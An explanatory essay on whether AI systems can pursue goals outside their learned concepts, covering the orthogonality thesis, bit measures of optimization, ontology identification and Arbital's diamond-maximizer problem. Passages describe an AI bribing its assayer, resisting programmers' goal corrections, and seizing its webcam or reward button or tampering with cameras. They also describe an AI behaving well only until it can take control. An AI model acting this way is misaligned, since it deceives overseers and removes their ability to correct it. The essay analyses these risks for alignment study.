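# Whether a system can optimize for goals stated outside its learned concepts

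## What is the question, and why does it matter for AI risk?

An artificial intelligence (AI) system trained on data represents the world in whatever categories its training produced. A chess program's categories are squares, pieces and moves, while a language model has a very large number of categories learned from human writing. Either system can be extremely good at achieving goals stated in its categories, but it is much less clear whether that ability carries over to a goal those categories cannot express. This matters for AI risk because several well-known arguments about dangerous AI rely on the orthogonality thesis, the claim that an agent of almost any intelligence could have almost any goal.

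Suppose a machine sorts objects only by colour. Ten pairs of objects pass it on a belt, each with one red object and one blue one, and the machine puts one object from each pair in a tray. It is very good at telling red from blue, even in poor light, but it represents an object only by its colour and position. Its owner now wants as many magnetic objects in the tray as possible. Exactly one object in each pair is magnetic, and the machine can reach both equally easily, but it can't choose by magnetism because it has no category for "magnetic". If it keeps picking the red object, it will fill the tray with magnets if the supplier happens to paint every magnet red, but it will do no better than chance if colour and magnetism are unrelated.

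Optimization means steering the world toward outcomes that rank high in some ordering, such as trays ranked by how many red objects they hold. The machine's ontology is the set of objects, properties and distinctions it uses to model the world, here little more than colours and positions. A learned feature is a quantity that a trained system computes internally and can use in its predictions and choices, such as the estimated redness of one patch of the camera image. A concept is a feature, or a stable combination of features, that tracks one kind of thing across varied situations. The redness estimate is a concept only if it still picks out red objects when the lamp dims.

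A system's goal is the ranking of outcomes that its choices actually serve. In *General Purpose Intelligence*, Armstrong offers a rough test for whether an agent has a goal, which is whether it reaches similar outcomes from very different starting positions. If it ends up making ice cream whatever the circumstances, ice cream is one of its goals. Reward is the number that a training process gives a system to score what it did. A system's goal can differ from what it was rewarded for. For example, a machine that was rewarded for red objects, in a factory where the red objects were also the shiny ones, may end up preferring shiny objects.

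### Optimization measured in bits

How much optimization has a system done? The AI safety writer Yudkowsky, in *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008), proposed a way to put a number on it. Rank all the possible outcomes. Count those that are at least as good as the one the system reached, divide by the total, and express the smallness of that fraction as a logarithm:

$$\text{bits} = \log_2 \frac{\text{number of possible outcomes}}{\text{number at least as good as the outcome reached}}$$

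*Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023), a review of such proposals, gives the example of reaching the second best of eight outcomes. Two of the eight, or 1 in 4, are at least that good, which counts as 2 bits because four is two times two. An outcome in the best 1 in 1,024 counts as 10 bits, because 1,024 is ten twos multiplied together. Each additional bit halves the fraction of outcomes that are at least as good. If some outcomes are more likely than others to begin with, the fraction is replaced by the probability of doing at least this well without an optimizer, so 10 bits means a 1 in 1,024 chance.

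The sorting machine makes ten choices between two objects, so 1,024 trays are possible. If it fills the tray with red objects, only one tray ranks that high by redness, and the machine scores 10 bits. If five of those ten objects turn out to be magnetic and the trays are ranked by number of magnets instead, 638 trays have at least five magnets, so the same tray scores about 0.7 bits. With the supplier who paints all magnets red, the machine would score 10 bits in both rankings, even though it has no category for magnets.

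The score therefore depends on a preference ordering that the observer supplies. Yudkowsky says explicitly that an observer who doesn't know a mind's preferences must use some of the evidence to infer them, and can use only the rest to estimate its power. On the red-magnet belt, even that inference would not settle much, because "takes red objects" and "takes magnets" fit the behaviour equally well. The formula has no term for what happens inside the system, so a high score doesn't prove that the system represents the ordering, and a low score doesn't show whether it lacked the concept, the skill or the means.

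A commenter on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* makes a related complaint, using the example of two buttons, one that brings about the best possible world and one that delivers a taco. Pressing the first counts as vastly more optimization, although both are equally easy to press. The commenter also thinks finding the right default probabilities is nearly the whole problem. These are obvious for ten coin flips over a tray, but not for most things people care about.

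A more recent mathematical paper, *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026), leaves the same gap. It defines an optimizer as a rule with three inputs: power $k$, a target function $g$ that scores every state of the world, and a starting probability distribution over those states. The rule returns a new distribution, which is identical to the starting one when $k$ is zero. As $k$ grows, the average score never falls, and in the limit nearly all the probability is on states close to the best one. One such rule multiplies the starting probability of each state $x$ by $e^{k g(x)}$ and then rescales so the probabilities sum to one.

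Let $g$ count the magnets in the tray, and let all trays be equally likely at the start. The chance of ending up with the magnetic object from any given pair is then $e^k/(1+e^k)$, which is one half at $k=0$ and about 95% at $k=3$. The calculation doesn't include how the machine tells which object is magnetic. The definition requires only that $g$ be measurable, a mild technical condition that a count of magnets meets just as well as a count of red objects. This isn't a problem in the paper itself, because Cross and colleagues study agents that already have a value function of their own, one that differs slightly from ours. But a reader who takes $k$ to be "how capable the system is" and then plugs in any $g$ has assumed that capability carries over to every goal, which is the point in dispute.

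### Weak and strong orthogonality

Bostrom (2012) named the orthogonality thesis in *The Superintelligent Will*. He pictures intelligence and final goals as perpendicular axes of a graph, where more or less every point represents a possible agent. By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and means-ends reasoning. An agent could be highly skilled at all three and use that skill to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay.

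Bostrom allows that a very simple system might not have enough memory to hold very complex motives. He also says that a set of motivations may have to be functionally integrated with an agent's decision processes for the agent to "have" them. He treats this as a minor qualification about processing power, but it is the whole problem for the sorting machine. The owner can type "maximize magnets" into a settings file, but the machine's decision process won't use it.

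In *Orthogonality Thesis*, Yudkowsky separates a weak form of the thesis from a strong one. The weak form is that agents of any intelligence can exist with any kind of goal. The strong form adds that no goal makes an intelligent agent harder to build, beyond the difficulty of computing how to achieve it. On the strong form, if $U$ is a function that scores outcomes, the only hard part of pursuing $U$ should be working out which policies lead to high scores. The agent would not need a flaw in its reasoning that keeps it from noticing that its goal is pointless.

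In his argument, aliens offer people a fortune for every paperclip they make. People would have no special difficulty working out how to make paperclips in bulk, so a mind that wants paperclips for their own sake could do it at least as well. The claim excludes goals that people couldn't achieve for any payment, such as keeping the number of apples on a table both even and odd.

The test works for paperclips because the people in the story already know what a paperclip is. A human paid according to the magnet would fetch a piece of iron and start checking, but payment would not help the colour sorter. The story compares two minds that both understand the goal and differ only in why they pursue it, so it does not cover a mind that lacks the concept. Armstrong, who defends a restricted version of the thesis, explicitly leaves this case out. He limits himself to goals of feasible complexity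 that do not refer to the agent's own intelligence, and argues that any measurable goal can be paired with a reward signal. In a footnote he sets aside the symbol grounding problem, which is the problem of how symbols inside a system come to refer to things outside it.

### What the risk arguments need

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, reduce the standard argument that superintelligent AI poses an existential risk to two premises. The first is that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control. The second, orthogonality, is that any level of intelligence can go with any goals. Without orthogonality, one could hope that a sufficiently clever system would work out what is good and do it.

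In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, the philosopher Tarsney (2025) describes a longer argument in which orthogonality is a later step. The argument begins with instrumental convergence, the idea that some things are useful for almost any final goal. Power is the main candidate, so agents might seek it by default. Developers would then have to be confident, before release, that they had trained this tendency out. Orthogonality is one of two reasons for doubting that they could be, since high intelligence would not guarantee an aversion to power or a concern for human welfare. The other is that giving an agent the intended values may be hard in its own right. The final premise is that a superhuman power-seeker would be catastrophic. Tarsney defends only part of the argument and is unsure how much weight the whole deserves.

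Orthogonality alone does not imply that AI will cause a catastrophe. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) argues that the case for catastrophe also needs a strong version of instrumental convergence, which the leading defences do not establish. Yudkowsky uses orthogonality to support two more modest claims: that it is possible to build a nice AI, and that if people try and fail, the AI will not decide to be nice on its own.

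Müller and Cannon have an example that illustrates the role of concepts. It is close to the magnet case, though they use it to argue that the standard argument relies on two different meanings of "intelligence". A chess program could play far better than any human and know nothing about the world beyond its 64 squares, not even what the pieces look like. They ask how such a program could ever go beyond chess and become a threat. Measured in bits, it has a great deal of optimization power, but only with respect to orderings of chess positions.

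If the same holds for much broader systems, a system could only pick up goals by accident if they were built from what it has learned. A system trained on human writing presumably has some concept of money, of approval and of deceiving people, and those are enough for a misaligned goal (one its designers did not intend). The limit would also apply to good goals, so designers who want a system to protect something it models badly would run into the owner's problem with the magnets.

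### Designing an agent and redirecting one

The orthogonality thesis addresses whether someone could build a capable agent with a given goal, not whether someone could redirect an existing agent to that goal. Yudkowsky states it as a claim that at least one suitable agent exists in the space of possible designs, and he gives AIXI-tl, a theoretical agent that maximizes a reward signal, as an example of a design that can't take on every goal. AIXI-tl can care only about direct functions of its sense data, and making it care about diamonds out in the world would not be easy. Armstrong likewise declines to argue that one agent's goals and intelligence can vary freely over time.

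The same restriction appears in *Orthogonality*, an online supplement by Yudkowsky and Soares to their book on AI risk. They argue that for every mind that can calculate how to produce tiny titanium cubes, there is some other mind with those calculations wired straight into its actions. This claim concerns the second mind and leaves open what anyone can do with the first. They add that it implies nothing about how easy any particular goal is to instil.

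Armstrong points out that if a programmer has written an agent's utility function (the rule that scores outcomes) as a separate part of the code, one could simply substitute another. But the new function can only score what the agent's predictions describe. Suppose one part of the sorting machine predicts what the tray will contain, another searches through the possible choices, and a single line of code counts the red objects. If the owner replaces that line with one that counts magnetic objects, it won't work, because the predictions list only colours and positions. The owner could buy a different machine with a magnetic sensor, which would support the claim about design, but the old machine still couldn't select magnetic objects. Neural networks usually don't have a separate line to replace, and Armstrong treats them as a harder case that needs its own arguments.

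Weak orthogonality could therefore be true of every goal while a given system remained unable to pursue most of them.

### Frozen, learning and retrained systems

Whether a running system can take on a goal outside its learned concepts may also depend on what can still change in it. *Breaking down the training/deployment dichotomy* starts from the usual picture, in which developers modify a model's parameters (its internal numerical settings) during training and often leave them fixed once the model is in use. It then describes cases that mix training and deployment.

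A frozen system has fixed parameters and retains no information that could add a distinction to its ontology. The colour sorter as described so far is frozen, so it will collect magnets only to the extent that colour or position happens to correlate with magnetism.

Other systems learn while they act. In the discussion under Ngo's *Distinguishing claims about training vs deployment*, one reader doubts that a sharp line between training and use will hold up. He cites KataGo, a leading program for the board game Go, whose training continued while people were using it, and expects future agents to learn as they go or to write things down for later. Fixed parameters are therefore not enough to make a system frozen, because notes might partly substitute for new parameters. In principle, the colour sorter could use notes to learn about magnets, which attract each other, so some objects in the tray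 will slide together, and the sorter detects position. If it could store which objects slid and use the record later, it would have the beginnings of a category that its training never gave it, whereas a frozen sorter would detect the same movement and keep picking red objects.

In the retrained case, people train the system again with new data or a new reward, which changes its parameters from outside. The owner might now reward the machine for every magnet in the tray. This may change both what the machine can distinguish and what it pursues, and the two changes need not be independent. Ngo uses the term "process orthogonality" for the idea that they are independent. On this view, one part of development makes a system intelligent, another gives it goals, and each could vary greatly without much effect on how well the other works. He thinks this is at best a rough simplification. An agent's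 training tasks shape its abilities and goals together, and a sorter that isn't rewarded for telling magnets from other objects is unlikely to develop the feature.

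## In what ways can a goal lie outside a system's concepts?

The colour sorter fails at magnets because nothing in it distinguishes them from other things. Other goals fall outside a system's concepts for different reasons, and some of those problems are much easier to fix. A goal might combine familiar features in an unfamiliar way, group things differently than the system does, or refer to something that doesn't exist. A system might also have the right concept but never use it when choosing.

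To tell whether a missing concept limits a system's competence or only makes the goal hard to convey, suppose an engineer could make any change to how the system chooses but couldn't change its features. If no such change would make the system good at the goal, the missing concept limits its competence. If some change would, the system has the features it needs, and the only difficulty is conveying the goal to it.

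### A new combination of familiar features

Suppose the owner wants red objects in the odd-numbered slots of the tray and blue objects in the even-numbered ones. The sorter has never made this pattern, but the pattern depends only on colour and position, which the sorter already detects. Let $r$ be $+1$ for a red object and $-1$ for a blue one, and let $s$ be $+1$ for an odd slot and $-1$ for an even one. Then $r \times s$ is $+1$ exactly when the object is in a correct slot, and the sum over a perfect tray is 10.

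A machine that only adds a score for colour to a score for slot can't produce the pattern. Both objects in a pair are candidates for the same slot, so the slot's score cancels out and the machine picks the same colour every time. The engineer would have to make it multiply the scores instead, but she wouldn't need to add a new feature.

If a frozen sorter has a separate line of code for scoring trays, the owner can put $r \times s$ there and get the pattern immediately. Without that line, it will keep picking red. A learning sorter could find the pattern by trial and error if it had some signal about which slots were right. Retraining with a reward for the pattern could have the same effect.

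Some combinations are hard to compute. If red stands for 1 and blue for 0, a full tray represents a ten-digit binary number, and the owner could ask for a prime. The sorter would need to do arithmetic, but the strong orthogonality thesis already makes an exception for the difficulty of working out how to achieve a goal.

### A distinction the system never draws

The engineer can't write a reliable rule for picking out magnets using only colour and position. Two pairs of objects can look identical to the camera, each with a red object on the left and a blue one beside it, even though the red object is the magnet in one pair and the blue object is the magnet in the other. Any rule based only on colour and position treats the two pairs alike, so it can't reliably get both right. This limits the sorter's competence, and a frozen sorter can't overcome the limit by itself.

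Retraining may help, but only if the sensors record the difference. If the magnets have slightly duller paint, the camera images contain a clue, and a new reward might lead the machine to develop a feature for dullness. If the images contain no clue, the owner needs another sensor.

A learning system can sometimes add a missing distinction while in use. In *Interactive Acquisition of Fine-grained Visual Concepts by Exploiting Semantics of Generic Characterizations* (2023), an agent has to identify an object marked by a box in an image. It may have no concept of a brandy glass. When a teacher says "This is a brandy glass", the agent adds the concept to its vocabulary and stores the object as the only positive example, with no negative examples. With one example, the agent has very little information about how to separate brandy glasses from wine glasses.

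### Different dividing lines

An atom is carbon if its nucleus has six protons. The number of neutrons can vary, so carbon-12 has six and carbon-14 has eight. Someone who learned the word "carbon" before the discovery of neutrons would never have considered whether to include both. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Kinds* notes that atomic number, the number of protons, is enough to pick out any element, so both count as carbon. Whether microscopic structure also settles the boundaries of more complex chemical kinds, such as molecules, is disputed.

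A system that sorts atoms only by weight, to the nearest whole unit, would put carbon-14 in the same bin as ordinary nitrogen, which also weighs 14 units. No combination of bins contains all the carbon and nothing else, so an engineer couldn't make the system collect exactly the carbon. In practice, bins 12 and 13 hold nearly all the carbon on Earth, so the failure would matter only to someone who cared about carbon-14.

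A system that counts protons and neutrons separately doesn't have this problem. It can define "carbon" as every bin with six protons, or exclude carbon-14 if the owner prefers. A jeweller probably wouldn't mind a few carbon-14 atoms in a diamond, but a buyer who wanted no radioactivity would. The system can serve either of them, but someone has to specify which.

The frozen weight-sorter cannot split its mixed bin. A version that can still learn might detect that some atoms in the bin decay while others don't, and split the bin on that basis. It would then need to determine which part its old goal covers. Retraining on labelled atoms could both split the bin and show which part the goal covers, but if those atoms included no carbon-14, the sorter's treatment of carbon-14 would depend on how it happened to generalize.

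### Something that doesn't exist

Suppose the owner believes a ghost haunts the factory and wants the tray that makes the ghost happiest. Discussions of how AI could learn human values often use ghosts as an example, because people can care about things that exist only in their beliefs.

If the goal is to make a ghost happy and there is no ghost, no tray can achieve it, so all 1,024 possible trays tie. Every tray is at least as good as the one the system picks, and the formula for optimization gives $\log_2(1024/1024) = 0$ bits for any system. Rewiring the system, giving it a better sensor or making it much cleverer wouldn't help. It would be odd to call this failure a limit on the sorter's competence, because the owner hasn't said what they want if there is no ghost.

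A frozen sorter can't do anything about this. A learning system with broad enough knowledge could find out that there are no ghosts and ask the owner what to do instead. Retraining is riskier because the owner can reward only trays that he believes please the ghost. The machine might get very good at producing those trays, which is achievable but is a different goal from pleasing the ghost.

### A concept that choices don't use

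Finally, suppose the sorter does have a magnetic sensor, installed for printing a maintenance log. The log correctly lists every magnet, but the part of the machine that makes choices receives only colours. The machine has the concept of a magnet and still fills the tray with red objects.

The engineer can fix this with one wire. If she doesn't, a frozen sorter will keep logging magnets but ignoring them when it makes choices. A sorter that is still learning might start to use the sensor if its learning adjusts its choices and some signal favours magnets. Otherwise it might only get better at logging them. Retraining a sorter with the sensor to choose magnets, using a reward, should be easier than retraining the original, because the training only has to connect an existing feature to the choices, not create one.

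A system can perform badly at a goal even though it has all the abilities the goal requires. If a sorter fails this way, its tray will look just like that of a sorter with no magnetic sensor.

### Seeking "whatever the assayer calls gold"

People often pursue things they can't recognise. A woman who can't tell gold from other yellow stones can still collect gold by taking a sackful to an assayer, someone who tests metals, and keeping whatever he calls gold. Perhaps an AI system could also pursue a goal outside its concepts by relying on someone else's.

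The philosophers Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam offered accounts of how words can work like this. Both accounts are versions of semantic externalism, the view that what a word refers to depends partly on things outside the speaker's head.

Kripke's version appears in *Naming and Necessity*, a series of lectures from 1970. He imagines people introducing the word "gold" by pointing to some items and naming the substance found in almost all of them. They don't need to know what that substance is. When scientists later discover that it has atomic number 79, they learn something about gold, and the word keeps its meaning. Fool's gold isn't gold, even though it looks like it. If an optical illusion had made gold look yellow when it was really blue, Kripke thinks the newspapers would report that gold is blue, not that gold doesn't exist. Speakers pass the word on to one another, so people who have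 never seen gold can refer to it too.

Putnam argued that what a word refers to depends on both the physical world and the speaker's community. He imagined a planet just like Earth, except that its lakes contain a different chemical that looks and tastes like water. In 1750 nobody on either planet could have told the two liquids apart. A person on Earth and an exact double on the other planet could have had all the same thoughts and still used "water" to refer to different liquids. Putnam also said that he couldn't tell an elm from a beech. His word "elm" still referred to elms, because other English speakers could tell the difference. He called this the division of linguistic labour.

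Some philosophers reject that last idea and hold that the meaning of a speaker's words depends on the speaker's own understanding. Whichever side is right, the woman with the stones needs the assayer, because she can't recognize gold herself. Kripke himself says that a blind man can use "light" for the same phenomenon as everyone else and still seem to have lost a great deal, perhaps enough for us to say that he has a different concept. He can ask for a lamp to be on, but he needs some way other than sight to check that it is.

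Reference can also fail. Kripke allows that the original sample of gold might include a few pieces of fool's gold, which people would later reject. If the sample turned out to be much more mixed, they might decide that there were two kinds of gold, or drop the word. An agent whose goal depended on such a word would need to know which option its owner preferred.

### How far a description can take an agent

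A goal can lack a matching concept in a system but still be expressible as a new combination of features the system can represent. Suppose an inspector sits beside the frozen colour sorter with a lamp that turns red whenever the object in front of him is magnetic. The sorter can't represent "magnetic", but it can represent "the lamp is red", which is just a colour at a position. The engineer makes the sorter show the inspector one object from each pair, keep that object if the lamp turns red, and otherwise take its partner. After ten tests, the sorter will have filled the tray with magnets.

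The sorter alone is no more competent than before, since the inspector supplies the distinction. The description also has to use concepts the system already has. It wouldn't help a machine that couldn't detect the lamp or couldn't connect its colour to the object being tested.

The number of tests depends heavily on what the inspector is willing to examine. Suppose he looks only at full trays and reports only whether every object is magnetic. The sorter may then have to try all 1,024 trays, and will need about 500 attempts on average. More generally, an agent that guesses at random and learns only whether each guess is good enough needs about $2^b$ attempts to achieve $b$ bits of optimization, which is over a billion at 30 bits. Some trials can't be repeated, such as a surgeon's choice of operation.

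A description is therefore most useful when the agent can easily test small pieces before committing to anything, and much less useful for planning. The woman with the sack can sort stones she already has, but to know where to dig, she needs to predict what the assayer would say about rock that is still underground.

### Wanting the gold or wanting the verdict

The goal "whatever the assayer calls gold" is ambiguous. It could mean the substance his tests are supposed to detect, or anything he says is gold. If he mistakes a lump of pyrite for gold, the lump satisfies the goal only in the second sense. An agent pursuing the goal in that sense could also satisfy it by bribing him.

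Yudkowsky describes a similar problem in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001), an early proposal for designing AI with good goals. He distinguishes three ways in which an AI might hold a goal:

- It aims at whatever its concept currently contains. It could then succeed by replacing the contents with something easier, a form of what he calls wireheading, where the indicator of success takes the place of success.
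- It aims at a fixed description. It then has no reason to swap the contents, but it will resist correction. If programmers want to delete one of its three goals, it predicts that allowing this will achieve two of its current goals and that refusing will achieve all three.
- It aims at something external, and treats its description as an approximation. It can then accept a correction as information about what it was aiming at all along.

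Only the last of these treats the assayer the way the woman presumably does. Yudkowsky gives a numerical example about an AI that learns from its programmers which actions are "Friendly", and the same numbers work for gold. Suppose that 90,000 of 100,000 stones are gold. The assayer approves 72,000 of these, wrongly rejects 9 and says nothing about the rest. Of the 10,000 stones that aren't gold, he rejects 9,000, wrongly approves 100 and says nothing about 900. An agent that starts out 90% sure a stone is gold should become 99.86% sure if he approves it, and should think there is only a 0.1% chance that it's gold if he rejects it. If he says nothing, the agent should become about 95% sure it's gold, because he comments more often on stones that aren't.

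If the agent bribes him to approve everything, his approval no longer carries information, so the probability stays at 90%. The bribe satisfies an agent that wants approval but gains nothing for one that wants gold.

Yudkowsky warns that attaching probabilities to goals isn't enough to produce the better kind of agent. If the probabilities simply rise and fall when certain signals arrive, the signals may become the real goal. He argues for a way to design a hand-built system, and doesn't show that training would produce an agent that holds its goals this way.

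### Learning the missing concept first

An agent that keeps asking the assayer may eventually do better to learn what gold looks like. If 1 stone in 100 is gold and each test costs \$1, finding a piece of gold costs \$100 in tests on average. Learning to recognise gold perfectly for \$2,000 would therefore break even after twenty pieces. It would break even sooner if tests were more expensive or gold were rarer, and it may be essential if the agent has to act without an assayer.

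The goal can therefore give an agent a reason to acquire the concept it lacks, but only if the agent represents that something is missing and is able to learn. The woman knows she can't recognise gold, but the original colour sorter doesn't represent magnets as something it can't identify, so nothing prompts a question.

A robot can have a word for something it hasn't yet learned to recognise. The robot in *Improving Grounded Natural Language Understanding through Human-Robot Dialog* (2019), which can deliver objects to people and move them between places, starts with words such as "yellow" in its vocabulary but no labelled examples of yellow things. At that point, "yellow" is in effect a placeholder for whatever the speaker calls yellow. The robot learns to detect yellow things by asking people questions during its tasks and retraining its recognition models as they answer. *Acquiring Grounded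 Representations of Words with Situated Interactive Instruction* (2025) describes an agent that can start a lesson itself when it doesn't know enough to continue. Its instructor can also ask questions to check what it has learned.

A concept is harder to learn when the agent has no word for it. *Reasoning about Unforeseen Possibilities During Policy Learning* (2018) describes an agent that is unaware of some factors that affect its decisions. The agent discovers these factors through trial and error and instruction, and rebuilds its set of options and its causal model as it goes. Most of the earlier theories the paper discusses predict when unawareness will lead an agent away from the best choice, but don't explain how evidence could make the agent aware.

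Designers deliberately gave each of these systems a way to add concepts. The systems show that an agent can learn a concept to complete a task, but not that a system trained for something else would start doing so.

After the lesson, the agent's new detector is still only an estimate of what gold is. If its teacher used a sack without pyrite, the detector may have learned to recognise anything yellow and shiny. An agent that treats the detector as the definition of gold will then fill its sack with pyrite and never find out. If its goal is still the metal itself, it has a reason to send a stone back to the assayer now and then.

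## Could an agent with unlimited computing power be told to maximize diamonds?

A small machine that fails at an unfamiliar goal may just lack computing power. To rule that out, we can imagine an agent with as much computing power as it could ever use. In *Diamond maximizer*, a page on the AI alignment website Arbital, Yudkowsky (2015) posed the problem of writing, but not running, a program that would create as much diamond as possible if it ran on an impossibly large computer.

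He chose diamond because it has a precise definition. If he had asked for a program that makes people happy, a failure might only have shown that happiness is hard to define. On Arbital's definition, the agent's score is the total time that carbon atoms, including carbon-14, spend bonded to exactly four other carbon atoms. A million such atoms lasting two years score the same as two million lasting one year. Graphite scores nothing because each of its atoms bonds to only three others.

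The easiest version of the problem also places the agent's computer outside the physics of the world it acts on, so the agent can't damage its own hardware by accident. It includes no rivals that could predict the agent's actions, so the agent doesn't have to outguess anyone.

Hutter (2003) points out in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* that unlimited computing power would make perfect chess trivial but not driving a car, because it is hard even to say exactly what the driving problem is. Making diamonds seems closer to chess, but Yudkowsky still counted it as an open problem.

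### How AIXI chooses

The best-known model of an agent with unlimited computing power is Hutter's AIXI. On each turn, AIXI outputs an action and receives an observation (such as an image from a webcam) and a reward, which together form its input. It assumes only that some computer program produces its inputs in response to its actions. It isn't told which program, so it considers all of them.

To choose an action, AIXI throws out every program that would have produced different inputs from the ones it has received so far. It gives each remaining program a weight that halves with every additional bit of length, so simple explanations count for more. Then it works out how much reward each program predicts for each way of acting, and takes the action with the highest weighted total:

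$$\text{action}=\arg\max_{a}\;\max_{p}\;\sum_{q}2^{-\ell(q)}\,V(p,q)$$

Here $q$ runs over the remaining programs, $\ell(q)$ is the length of $q$ in bits, and $p$ runs over all policies (complete rules for acting) that start with action $a$. $V(p,q)$ is the total future reward the agent would get by following $p$ if $q$ were the true environment.

Suppose only two programs remain, one 10 bits long and one 12 bits long. The shorter one has four times the weight, so AIXI gives it a probability of 80% and the longer one 20%. There are two buttons, and for simplicity AIXI looks only one turn ahead. The shorter program predicts a reward of 1 for the left button and 0 for the right, while the longer one predicts 0 for the left and 3 for the right. The left button is worth 0.8 on average and the right one 0.6, so AIXI presses the left. If it gets no reward, it throws out the shorter program and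 presses the right button next time.

*From AGI to ASI* (2026) explains that no other agent gets more reward than AIXI on average across all computable environments, with simpler environments counting more. One proposed measure of intelligence is this average, so AIXI is the most intelligent agent possible by that measure. It still doesn't get the highest possible reward in every environment, and no computer could run it, because some of the quantities in its formula are uncomputable.

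Arbital therefore also uses a finite version, AIXI-tl, which considers only programs shorter than $l$ bits that run in less than time $t$. It would still be far too large to build. Hutter's bounded agent, which also needs a system for proving things about programs, takes about $t \cdot 2^l$ time to run. For 300-bit programs, that is about $10^{90}$ times $t$.

### Why nobody can find the diamonds

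Suppose someone tries to turn AIXI into a diamond maximizer by replacing $V(p,q)$ in the formula with $D(p,q)$, the amount of diamond that would exist if $q$ were the true environment. AIXI can read $V$ directly because every program outputs the reward. The programs don't output the amount of diamond, so computing $D$ would require finding the diamond in their internal workings.

A program that predicts the webcam's images well presumably contains some representation of the room. But AIXI checks only its programs' outputs, so the programs can represent the room in different formats. One program might store a diamond ring as a list of atoms, and another as a shape, a weight and a rule for how it reflects light.

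Arbital's companion page, *Ontology identification problem*, gives a stranger example. A program might simulate a universe in which a superintelligent civilization evolves, and give that civilization a reason to predict AIXI's webcam. To count diamonds using this program, $D$ would have to decode the simulated universe, find the civilization, decode its thoughts and look for a concept resembling diamond. Even then, $D$ would succeed only if the civilization happened to have calculated how much diamond there is around AIXI.

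Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, call this the ontology identification problem. The problem is to take a goal stated in one ontology and find what it refers to in a model of the world that may use another. They also ask which types of model make this possible.

Giving AIXI a more flexible way of scoring its inputs doesn't solve the problem. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) extends AIXI to a much wider class of utility functions than sums of rewards, but these functions still depend only on the history of the agent's actions and inputs. Suppose one possible world has a diamond in front of the webcam and another has a very good photograph of one. If the two worlds produce the same inputs whatever AIXI does, every such function gives them the same score.

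### Paying for pictures of diamonds

If AIXI were rewarded whenever its webcam showed a diamond, it would have a reason to produce pictures of diamonds, which are much easier to make than real ones. Arbital suggests it would build a device to take over the webcam and feed it images. *Formalizing Two Problems of Realistic World-Models* (Soares, 2015) has a similar example in which the reward depends on smiling human faces in a video stream. A very capable agent would probably put a photograph of smiling people in front of the camera and keep it there.

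A person could instead weigh the diamonds and press a reward button. AIXI would make real diamonds as long as that was the best way to get the button pressed, but it would no longer need them if it found a way to control the button. Soares argues that punishing attempts to take control would only teach a sufficiently capable agent to behave well until it could succeed. Better sensors would make fakes harder to produce, but the agent would still look for the easiest way to satisfy them.

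As evidence that designers can't foresee every shortcut, Soares cites an experiment in which Bird and Layzell used an evolutionary search to design a circuit that oscillates. The search found a circuit that used tracks on the circuit board as a radio and amplified signals from nearby computers. The experiment supports his point, but the circuit didn't take over the equipment that scored it. The argument that AIXI would do so rests on its formula, which has it maximize the reward it receives and doesn't refer to where that reward came from.

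Trained systems could have the same problem. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes a model that predicts what cameras will show and a planner that searches for actions leading to good-looking predictions. Some of those actions might tamper with the cameras, and the model may contain information about the tampering even though the predicted images look fine.

### A universe made only of atoms

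If the problem is that AIXI's programs can have any format, the designers could require one. Arbital's next agent, AIXI-atomic, considers only universes made of classical atoms, as a physicist might have described them in 1900. Every hypothesis uses the same format, which labels carbon atoms as type 6 and lists the atoms that each atom bonds to. A program can then easily measure the amount of diamond by counting the type-6 atoms that bond to exactly four other type-6 atoms.

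Arbital's example makes several generous assumptions. Classical physics fails for some familiar phenomena, such as the light from hot objects, so the designers can patch its rules to reproduce everything observed so far. Each hypothetical universe contains a single computer that runs the agent, and the agent can predict its webcam images from the simulated light hitting the webcam.

AIXI-atomic then works much like AIXI. It drops or downgrades universes that fit its observations badly. For each action, it calculates how much diamond each remaining universe would contain over some finite period, weights the results by probability, and takes the action with the highest total.

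When AIXI-atomic sees the results of experiments in nuclear and quantum physics, it can't conclude, as people would, that carbon atoms have parts, because none of its hypotheses include such atoms. The simplest explanation available to it is that an enormous computer somewhere, built out of classical atoms, is simulating quantum physics and sending the results to the webcam.

The enormous computer would eventually become the more probable explanation, even though it sounds absurd. Suppose, using made-up numbers, that adding a special rule to classical physics for each surprising experiment takes 10 bits, while describing the computer and its program takes a million. Until the 100,000th experiment, the special rules take fewer bits. After another 100 experiments they take 1,000 more bits than the computer, which makes the computer $2^{1000}$ times as probable.

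AIXI-atomic now tries to maximize diamond in the universe that contains the enormous computer. In its model, a diamond in our world is a pattern in the computer's memory and contains no type-6 atoms of its own. Filling our galaxy with diamonds would not increase its utility unless that led to more diamonds outside the computer. Arbital doesn't predict what the agent would do. The agent might look for ways to influence whoever operates the computer, if it thinks anyone does.

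The strange belief needn't make the agent less capable. The agent predicts quantum experiments as accurately as its simulated physics allows, so it could design lasers or nuclear reactors if they helped it, but it would use them for a purpose nobody intended.

### Believing in fundamental carbon and caring about it

Arbital points out that one could equally say that AIXI-atomic fails because it can't believe in quantum physics or because it cares only about fundamental carbon, meaning carbon atoms that have no parts. This is because an agent that gives zero probability to universes without fundamental carbon behaves exactly like one that believes in those universes but gives them all the same score.

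To see why, let $C$ be the set of universes with fundamental carbon. An agent that believes in other universes too, but gives each of them a constant score $k$ whatever happens there, assigns action $a$ an expected score of

$$\sum_{w\in C}P(w)\,U(w,a)\;+\;k\,P(\text{not }C)$$

where $P(w)$ is the probability of universe $w$ and $U(w,a)$ is the amount of diamond there if the agent takes action $a$. The second term is the same for every action, so it can't affect the choice. The first term differs from the expected score of an agent that believes only in $C$ by a constant factor, so both agents rank the actions in the same order.

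For example, suppose an agent is 99.9999% sure that our universe runs on quantum physics, but gives every quantum universe a score of zero. One action would produce 10 tonnes of diamond if fundamental carbon exists, and another would produce 20. The agent expects scores of 0.00001 and 0.00002, so it takes the second action. An agent certain that fundamental carbon exists expects scores of 10 and 20, and takes the same action.

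So adding quantum physics to AIXI-atomic's hypotheses wouldn't be enough to make it produce diamonds. If the scoring rule still counts type-6 atoms, it would count none in a quantum universe, and the agent would keep acting for the sake of the one-in-a-million case even though its picture of the world was correct.

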